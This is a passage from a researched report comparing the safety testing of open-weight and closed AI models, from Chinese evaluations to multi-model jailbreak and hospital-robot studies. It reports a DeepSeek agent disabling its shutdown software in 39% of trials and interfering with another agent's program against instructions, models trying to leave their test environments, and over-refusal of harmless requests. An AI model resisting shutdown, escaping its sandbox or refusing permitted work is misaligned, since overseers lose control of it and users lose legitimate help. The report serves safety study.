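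Liu and colleagues report that a model can become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its further training data is flawed. Anyone who adapts a downloaded open-weight model could cause this by accident, and the model's original developer would have no way to notice. In their hacking tests, the models consistently failed challenges that needed long planning, but this result is already dated, since GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's multi-step attack scenarios by October 2026.

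### Concordia AI's comparison of open and closed models

Concordia AI launched a platform in 2025 that tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its summary of the platform's first report, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, covers the third quarter of that year and contains the most direct Chinese comparison of open and closed models. The most capable models were mostly closed, but across the wider field the two groups were similar in capability and safety. Open-weight models scored notably lower only in biology. It is unclear from the summary whether that means lower capability, lower safety or both.

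Despite the similarity, results differed widely between developers. Concordia AI ran 31 jailbreak methods with the StrongREJECT test, on a scale where higher scores mean stronger safeguards. 40% of the models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 throughout.

These findings are consistent if the other closed models did no better than the open ones. They also help explain why CAISI found such a large gap in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. The American models it tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also did best in Concordia AI's tests. A comparison with xAI's Grok would probably have produced a smaller gap.

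Cisco's results fit less well with Concordia AI's, since Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on open models as on closed ones. Cisco's attacks adapted to each reply, while Concordia AI used a fixed list of methods, which could explain the difference.

Both groups did poorly at refusing harmful biology questions. On one set of questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. On another set, 40% refused more than 80% of the time. Results therefore depend heavily on the choice of questions, even within one subject.

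### The Fudan-led report

In January 2026, a group led by Fudan University published a broader comparison, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers five language models and two image generators. The group tested the language models on standard safety benchmarks, known jailbreaks, prompts in 18 languages, and compliance with regulatory frameworks. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is the only open-weight model among the five. Higher scores indicate safer behavior.

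| Model | Weights | Benchmarks | Under attack | 18 languages | Regulatory compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 91.59% | 54.26% | 77.50% | 90.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 88.06% | 41.17% | 67.00% | 73.54% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | closed | 82.09% | 31.43% | 51.75% | 64.58% |
| Qwen3-VL | open | 80.19% | 33.42% | 64.00% | 77.11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | closed | 66.60% | 46.39% | 45.97% | 45.97% |

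Qwen3-VL scored 33% under attack, below the closed-model average of 43%. It roughly matched that average on the benchmarks and beat it on the other two measures. ByteDance's Doubao, a closed model, had the lowest score under attack. With only one open model, the comparison can't show a general gap in either direction.

OpenAI's lead and the large drop in scores under attack both match the American tests. GPT-5.2 lost about 37 points and Doubao about 51. Grok was an exception, as it started with a low score but lost only 20 points and finished second under attack.

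Ma and colleagues' commentary mistakenly describes Grok as last or near last on every measure, when it placed second on one. It also ranks Doubao fifth on the multilingual test, although Doubao beat Grok. Grok's multilingual and compliance scores match to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The table is useful for large differences, but the individual Grok scores need checking.

When prompts included images, Qwen3-VL moved into second place, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the benchmarks (83.32% against 82.53%) and under attack (78.89% against 75.44%). GPT-5.2 scored higher under attack (97.24%) than on the image benchmarks (92.14%). The attacks that worked on text had no similar effect on images, so the report's conclusion that all models degraded substantially under attack holds only for text.

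### DeepSeek's tests of R1

DeepSeek added a safety report to its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the model with closed American models and reports results both with and without the company's filter, which most other tests in this field do not do.

The filter first compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, with 11 written safety rules. If V3 judges that the answer breaks a rule, the service can withdraw it. Requests that match no keyword skip this review, so the filter can miss harmful questions phrased in ways the list doesn't cover.

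DeepSeek wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, made up of 20 Chinese questions in each of 28 subjects and their English translations. GPT-4o graded each answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal, and the paper reports that human checks agreed with its grades more than 95% of the time. The table includes scores on HarmBench, which DeepSeek also ran itself.

| Model | Weights | Unsafe answers | Refusals | HarmBench score (higher is safer) |
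|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | closed | 9.0% | 50.4% | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 10.7% | 3.6% | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 22.0% | 17.1% | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | open | 13.8% | 5.4% | 83.0 |
| V3, no filter | open | 17.6% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
| V3 with filter | open | 5.3% | 25.4% | 96.0 |
| R1, no filter | open | 25.2% | 5.6% | 35.0 |
| R1 with filter | open | 8.5% | 27.3% | 89.3 |

Without the filter, R1 gave the most unsafe answers of any model. With it, R1 was about level with o1 and Claude. As in CAISI's comparisons with GLM-5.2, the closed models' results include any filters their providers ran, so the gap between R1's 25.2% and Claude's 10.7% may overstate the difference in training. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, did better than GPT-4o.

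The filter had a price. Adding it cut R1's unsafe answers by 16.7 points but raised refusals by 21.7. If the filter only replaces answers with refusals, the remaining 5 points were safe answers that it blocked by mistake. About 77% of its interventions were therefore correct,

16.7 ÷ 21.7 ≈ 0.77,

on a test in which every question touches on a sensitive subject. Among ordinary users, who ask far fewer dangerous questions, a larger share of the interventions would be mistakes.

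DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright, noting for example that R1 writes out song lyrics on request. Copyright can't be the whole explanation, because R1 without the filter also gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of DeepSeek's own questions about illegal activity, such as terrorism, drugs and hacking, compared with 14.1% for Claude and 12.3% for o1.

R1's visible reasoning also contributed. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and kept only the final answers, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0 to 58.0, so in many cases the reasoning contained harmful material that the answer left out. ChinAI reports that CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, also tested R1 together and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. A host can hide the reasoning from users, but anyone who runs the weights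 can read it.

The Stanford results in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) broadly support DeepSeek's figures. R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench, between DeepSeek's two unfiltered scores. Among closed models, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, but xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40, lower than R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost level with Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick at about 0.65.

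The paper claims that the filter helps most against jailbreaks. It recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service build a similar one, and it includes the rules that V3 applies. This advice implies that R1's trained refusals are not enough under attack, which agrees with Cisco's result. But the filter may not protect all of DeepSeek's services. FAR.AI jailbroke the later V4-Pro at least 98% of the time through the company's official API, so either DeepSeek ran no such filter there or the attacks got past it.

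DeepSeek didn't keep up this level of disclosure. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the company released V3.2 in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them.

### Fangcun AI's shutdown tests

In October 2026, Fangcun AI tested how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent, behaviour that refusal tests barely cover. The Reuters report *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, published in The Straits Times, describes 34 evaluations of whether the model exceeds its instructions, evades human oversight or improperly influences people.

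In one test, Fangcun AI warned the model that software was about to shut it down. The model disabled the software in 39% of trials, but in only 2% when Fangcun AI also told it to allow the shutdown. The danger is therefore mainly in deployments whose operators don't think to give that instruction. Explicit instructions didn't always work, however. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it.

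Fangcun AI's researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". DeepSeek's model card for V4.1 Flash attributes the changes in post-training to new data, including large numbers of automatically generated agent tasks. Rewarding a model for completing so many tasks could make it more inclined to keep working when someone tries to stop it, though Fangcun AI's results don't establish the cause of this behavior.

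The model improved on earlier V4 versions in several tests, including those on blackmail and on explicit permission to shut down. It also often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and Fangcun AI warns that the model may therefore behave differently in normal use. The 39% figure would be too low if the model behaves better when it expects an evaluation, but it could be too high if the model treats the scenario as fiction and disables the software more readily than it would in real work.

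Fangcun AI used DeepSeek's public API between 4 and 25 October. DeepSeek released the 1017 version on 17 October, so tests before that date probably covered the older versions. Fangcun AI's account includes no closed models, so the results don't show whether an American agent would have done better.

### What "safe" means in a Chinese test

Several of these evaluations follow rules that American tests don't. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), researchers at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom tested R1 and V3 against the risk categories in a Chinese government standard, "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". They did this partly because earlier studies, including Cisco's, hadn't tested R1 in Chinese. They acknowledge that their choice of questions and grading criteria introduces bias.

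Political content makes the biggest difference. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator has questioned models on politically sensitive subjects to check that they "embody core socialist values". Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to meet such rules and released the result as DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Mint's *Huawei launches DeepSeek-R1-Safe to block politically sensitive AI content* gives Huawei's own figures, which show nearly 100% success in blocking political, toxic and illegal content, but 40% when users disguised the request. Huawei reported an overall score of 83%. If that is a weighted average of the other two figures, plain requests have about 72% of the weight, and a test with more disguised requests would give a lower score.

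DeepSeek had no part in the project, which shows that open weights let other companies add refusals as well as remove them. Huawei reported that the retraining reduced the model's performance by less than 1%.

CAISI treats the same political behaviour as a fault and counts how often a model repeats Chinese government narratives. One round of training could therefore move a model up a Chinese ranking and down an American one. For example, if a test had 80 requests that both countries consider harmful and 20 political questions that only the Chinese rules say a model should refuse, the political questions could change a model's score by up to 20 percentage points, assuming each item counts equally.

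| Model | Harmful requests refused, of 80 | Political questions refused, of 20 | Score with political questions | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 80% | 75% |
| B | 72 | 0 | 72% | 90% |

Model A wins under the Chinese rules and loses by 15 points under the American ones, although its answers are the same.

The differences extend beyond politics. DeepSeek's filter rules require answers to follow "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations" and forbid teaching users how to get around network restrictions. Its test classes surrogacy and euthanasia, which are legal in some countries, as illegal medical practices, and includes questions on marital fidelity and the treatment of elderly relatives. An American model that discusses these subjects freely could be marked unsafe for following its own developer's policy. The effect on DeepSeek's comparison seems limited,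 since Claude and o1 still had the lowest unsafe rates of any unfiltered or commercially offered rival.

Some Chinese tests use foreign rules. Ma and colleagues, for example, measured compliance with NIST guidance, the EU's AI Act and Singapore's FEAT principles. Qwen3-VL came second on that measure, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, so Chinese legal categories can't explain its score.

Language also affects the result when the rules stay the same. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Doubao scored 30 points lower and GPT-5.2 scored 14 points lower across 18 languages than on the standard benchmarks, though the multilingual and standard tests used different prompts. Automated graders may also be less reliable in Chinese. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) provides Chinese questions for testing these graders alongside the models, and *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) uses human annotation.

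### Independence

Fangcun AI has a strong claim to independence from DeepSeek. It told Reuters that it received no money, free computing or special access from the company. Concordia AI's independence is less clear-cut because it wrote its 2026 framework with Z.ai, whose models any monitor of leading open-weight systems would need to cover. The collaboration came after the 2025 monitoring report but will matter for later editions. CAICT depends on companies to register and works with an industry alliance to attract them. The Fudan-led report lists no affiliation for four of its authors, which matters because it ranks commercial products.

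American testers have similar conflicts of interest. CAISI works for a government that wants American models to win, Cisco sells AI security products, and Anthropic tested a competitor's model. Chinese developers test their rivals too. In September 2026 Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, according to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to find answers. Qwen3.8 also tried, and Alibaba didn't measure whether any of the attempts succeeded.

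Concordia AI and the Fudan group both ranked American models first for safety, and DeepSeek published an unsafe-answer rate for R1 that was higher than any closed rival's. These results deserve more weight because they go against the testers' interests. They suggest that American bias alone is unlikely to explain OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead in American tests.

The greater weakness on the Chinese side is public disclosure. Colville reports that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. Neither country requires companies to disclose serious AI incidents publicly, but Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said the flaws were already public. It later removed the list from its website and now says future findings will appear in state vulnerability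 databases.

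## Studies that compare dozens of models

Testers in China and the United States found OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models among the hardest to misuse. A comparison that takes most of its closed models from these two companies will therefore tend to make closed models look safer. Studies of 20 or more models from many developers can better show whether open release itself is associated with unsafe behaviour, but two of them reached opposite conclusions.

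### Harmful orders to a hospital robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, April 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated robot that helps hospital patients. In each test, the model received a description of a patient's room, a list of the robot's skills and one instruction, and had to reply with a formatted command or refuse. The 270 harmful instructions covered nine categories, such as ignoring emergencies, stealing supplies and exposing patients' records, and none used a jailbreak. GPT-5.4 judged the responses against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke at least one principle.

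The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

| Family | Developer | Weights | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | closed | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Google | closed | 28.0% |
| GPT | OpenAI | closed | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | open | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Google | open | 64.4% |
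| Llama | Meta | open | 80.7% |

The closed models did not get their low violation rates by refusing every instruction. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each instruction into a harmless one and found no correlation across the 72 models between how often a model committed violations and how often it refused harmless instructions. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the versions with the fewest violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them.

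The grading is weaker, because one model judged every response and the researchers checked only 45 by hand. Some instructions are also less clearly harmful than others. One asks the robot to raise the oxygen supply on a life-support machine, which a nurse might legitimately request. Neither problem could easily produce a 49-point gap.

### Size, release date and medical training

Newer models had lower violation rates, among both open and closed models. Among the open models, larger ones also did better. Nakao and Takemoto then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to 45 of the open models. In percentage points, the result was

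violation rate = 69.2 − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × release date,

where size (on a logarithmic scale) and release date are measured in standard deviations above the average open model. A model one standard deviation newer than average, and of average size, would have a predicted rate of about 56%.

The closed models averaged about 28% when each family's mean is weighted by its number of models. For size and release date alone to explain that figure, the closed models would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations both newer and larger than the average open model. A difference that large in release date seems unlikely, and the study found that closed models had lower rates than open models of the same age. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the closed models are.

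The regression attributed almost none of the remaining variation to model family, which seems to contradict the large differences between developers in other tests. Nakao and Takemoto treat this result as only suggestive because the regression covered just four families. Age and developer were also hard to separate. Of the 46 open models, 17 were Llama 3 to 3.2 models, which Meta released in 2024, so some of the effect attributed to age may have been due to Meta's training.

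The open group also included 14 models with further training in medicine. Their violation rates averaged 3.4 points lower than those of their general-purpose counterparts, but only seven of the 14 improved, the number expected by chance. The UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. Medical training therefore doesn't explain the open group's high rate. But five of the six medical product lines build at least partly on Llama 3 or 3.1, so including them gave Meta's older models more weight in the open group.

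A hospital that runs an open model can't easily fix the problem with instructions. When the prompts for the 17 models with violation rates above 80% included reminders to behave responsibly, the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, one small model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%.

### One stylistic attack on 25 models

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested one stylistic attack on 25 models from nine providers, in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. Their 20 handwritten attack prompts succeeded 62% of the time on average. The success rate was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which are closed models, and 85% for Mistral Large and 50% for gpt-oss-120b, which are open. The researchers conclude that closed models had no systematic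 advantage, and that a model's provider matters more than whether its weights are public.

The study's results contradict the claim that closed models had no advantage. The study also ran 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, both unaltered and rewritten in the attack's style. Averaging the published rates by group shows that closed models did better than open-weight models in all three tests.

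| Test | 13 closed models | 12 open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 prompts, unaltered | 6.7% | 9.6% | 3 points |
| The same 1,200 prompts under the attack | 32.8% | 54.1% | 21 points |
| 20 hand-written attack prompts | 48.8% | 76.3% | 27 points |

The claim about providers is much better supported. Nearly all of the closed models' lead came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without their models, the rates on the hand-written prompts are 76% for closed models and 80% for open ones. On the 1,200 prompts under the attack, they are 57% and 62%.

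With only 20 hand-written prompts, the rates for single models are imprecise. The Wilson interval runs from 3% to 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 30% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b. The larger set gives more reliable comparisons. Three open-weight models, all of them also under test, graded the answers. Bisconti and colleagues checked the grades against human labels on 600 answers and report strong agreement.

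Three of the nine providers had both open and closed models in the study, which allows a comparison that holds the developer constant.

| Developer | Closed, hand-written prompts | Open, hand-written prompts | Closed, 1,200 prompts | Open, 1,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.0% | 57.5% | 3.8% | 16.1% |
| Alibaba | 90.0% | 70.0% | 55.4% | 69.1% |
| Mistral | 95.0% | 82.5% | 77.2% | 67.4% |

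OpenAI's open models did worse than its closed ones in both tests, while Mistral's did better in both. Alibaba's result depended on the test. The average gap across the three developers is about 7 points on the hand-written prompts and 5 on the larger set, far below the 27 and 21 points for the full groups. However, these averages are sensitive to how the developers are weighted. A standard regression with a term for each developer would give OpenAI more weight, because it supplied five of the ten models, and the gap on the hand-written prompts would rise to about 19 points.

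OpenAI's open gpt-oss models did worse than its closed GPT-5 in this study, although in OpenAI's own tests gpt-oss and the closed o4-mini resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5 in the same month, so age can't explain the difference. Filters might explain it, since Bisconti and colleagues used each provider's default safety settings. On the 1,200 prompts, gpt-oss-120b came close to GPT-5 (8.9% against 6.1%), so much of the open models' deficit there came from the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

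### Why the two studies disagree

Closed models had lower average rates in both studies, so the studies' data differ less than their conclusions. The size of the gap differs for several reasons.

| | Robot study | Stylistic-attack study |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 19 of 26 | 6 of 13 |
| Developers of the other closed models | Google | Google, Alibaba, Mistral, xAI |
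| Smallest open model | 0.6 billion parameters | About 20 billion |
| Age of the open models | Many from 2024 | All but one from 2025 |
| Task | Commands to a robot | Written answers |
| Attack | None | One, the same for every model |

The closed group in the robot study contained mostly models from the two companies that did best elsewhere, and the open group contained many small or old models. Bisconti and colleagues included closed models from Alibaba, Mistral and xAI and no very small open models, and both choices narrow the gap between the open and closed groups.

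The attack also changed which companies looked safe. Google's Gemini models averaged 28% in the robot study, which used no attack, and 88% on the hand-written attack prompts. The two tests did not use all the same Gemini versions, but the 60-point difference suggests that Gemini's refusals of plain requests don't hold against this attack. A study that counts Gemini among the closed models will therefore find a smaller gap under attack than without one.

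The task probably matters too. The open models gave unsafe answers to 9.6% of unaltered text prompts, but the median open model broke medical ethics in 72.8% of its responses as a robot controller. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that models refuse less reliably when replying in a fixed format. That could widen the gap if newer and more carefully trained models still refuse in such formats and others don't. They didn't test the same requests in plain text, so this explanation is a guess.

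Studies also use different judge models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in safety ratings on AILuminate, more than any other factor. Two studies with different judges can therefore report very different rates for similar behaviour.

### A gap without any effect of release

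A study's choice of models alone can create a gap between open and closed models. Suppose careful developers' models violate a rule 10% of the time and careless developers' models 70% of the time, whether or not the weights are public. If a tester picks five open models, four of them from careless developers, and five closed models, one of them from a careless developer, the open models will average a 58% violation rate and the closed models 22%.

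| | From careful developers | From careless developers | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 1 | 4 | (10 + 4 × 70) / 5 = 58% |
| Closed models | 4 | 1 | (4 × 10 + 70) / 5 = 22% |

The tester finds a gap of 36 points even though release type has no effect. The gap is the difference in the share of models from careless developers (80% against 20%) multiplied by the 60-point difference in violation rates between those models and the rest. Testing more models of the same kinds would make the 36-point figure more statistically certain, but it would reveal nothing more about the effect of openness.

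The developer is a confounder here because it is related to both release type and violations and can make one look like the cause of the other. Model size and age can also be confounders. If small models violate more often and the open group contains more of them, the open group will have a higher average violation rate.

Something similar happened in research on the security of code that models write. An earlier study followed four versions each of GPT, Claude and Llama, and measured the gap between how often a model's code works and how often it is also secure. GPT and Claude narrowed the gap significantly but Llama didn't, which looked like a split between closed and open models. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) repeated the work with seven families and found that every open-weight family had narrowed the gap on at least one measure, while Google's closed models had not narrowed it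 significantly on one of the measures. Llama was the only open family in the earlier study, and it supplied over a third of the open models in the robot study.

### Developer and size in other large studies

Other studies also point to differences between developers, but the results are mixed on how much openness adds to them. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) put models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google in its top tier. The highest and lowest average scores were 34 points apart, but with only ten evaluations per model, no model differed significantly from the others after correction for the number of comparisons. *DeepSight* (2026) found that open and closed models were about equally safe on text, but closed models had a clearer lead when prompts included images.

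*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), from the AI security company Lakera, tested 34 models as the basis of AI agents. The researchers collected 194,331 attacks from players of an online game and used the 210 strongest. Closed models generally resisted better, but the best open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. The players had developed the attacks against seven models, six of them closed, which may have made the test somewhat harder for closed models. But closed models may also have had an advantage, because the researchers note that these typically run with safeguards added by their providers, while they tested the open models without any.

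Shanghai AI Laboratory's *SciHazard* benchmark (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap in refusals between open and closed models, but it had more to do with individual models than with whether their weights were open. The researchers asked 19 standard models 2,400 hazardous scientific questions. They scored each answer from 0 to 5 by multiplying the severity of the question by how usable and how new the harmful content was. A refusal scored 0.

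| | 8 open models | 11 closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions refused | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| Average harm score | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| Average harm score when the model answered | 2.63 | 2.49 |
| Harmless questions refused | 23.9% | 32.8% |

The averages come from the rates Li and colleagues published for each model. When they answered, open and closed models gave about equally harmful content, so the gap came mainly from how often they refused. Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-397B had nearly the same harm score as its closed Qwen3.6-Plus (0.67 against 0.64) and refused far fewer harmless questions (21.8% against 56.8%).

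OpenAI's closed models differed more from one another than the open-weight and closed groups did. The reasoning model o3 refused 82.2% of the hazardous questions, while GPT-5.2 refused 17.5% but gave some of the least harmful answers. These differences may reflect changes in how OpenAI trains its models to handle dangerous subjects. A regression that assigns each developer one fixed level of safety would not capture them.

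Model size had no consistent effect on safety across the studies. Bisconti and colleagues found that smaller models often resisted their attack better than larger ones from the same provider, perhaps because the smaller models didn't understand the disguised request. Bazinska and colleagues found no meaningful effect of size, except that with reasoning on, the smallest models did worse than the next size up. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compared only open models, found that larger Gemma models were safer but larger gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama models were less safe. The robot study found a clearer effect of size, perhaps because it included very small models, some with around a billion parameters, which few companies would use to control a robot.

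Safety also varied widely by developer among the open models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* ranked gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next and Gemma as the safest open families, and Seed-OSS, Mistral and models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 as the most vulnerable. It also found a large safety difference between two versions of Qwen3-Next that shared a base model, only one of which was trained to reason. Bugaud's study of five open and five closed models found a large average gap between the two groups, whose developers also differed.

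### What a regression would need

A regression that could isolate the effect of open release would have roughly this form:

violation rate = developer + b × open + c × size + d × release date + error.

"Open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one, and "developer" is a separate baseline violation rate for each company. The coefficient b is the difference in violation rate between an open and a closed model of the same size and age from the same developer.

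Only developers with both open-weight and closed models provide information about b. If every careful developer kept its models closed and every careless one released them, no amount of data could separate the effect of carelessness from the effect of openness. In the robot study, Google was the only developer with both, and its Gemma models violated more than twice as often as its Gemini models. But the Gemma group included models as small as one billion parameters, so that comparison doesn't separate openness from size. Models from one developer tend to behave alike, so the precision of b depends more on the number of developers with both kinds than on the number of models.

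Size is the hardest variable to obtain, because developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts. A score on a common test of ability could replace it. The testers would also need to record whether each provider's filters were on, because otherwise b would combine their effect with any difference in the models' own refusals.

None of these studies includes such a regression. Nakao and Takemoto list open release among the factors they set out to separate, but their regression covers only open models, so it can't estimate b. They compared open and closed models only with a test that doesn't control for developer or size.

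Even a well-designed regression would miss one possible effect of openness. If a company releases the weights of all its models and trains them less carefully for that reason, the regression's developer term would include the resulting difference in safety.

Nakao and Takemoto published their instructions and evaluation code, so another group could test more models. Adding gpt-oss, the closed Qwen models, and Mistral's open and closed models would raise the number of developers with both open and closed models in the comparison from one to four.
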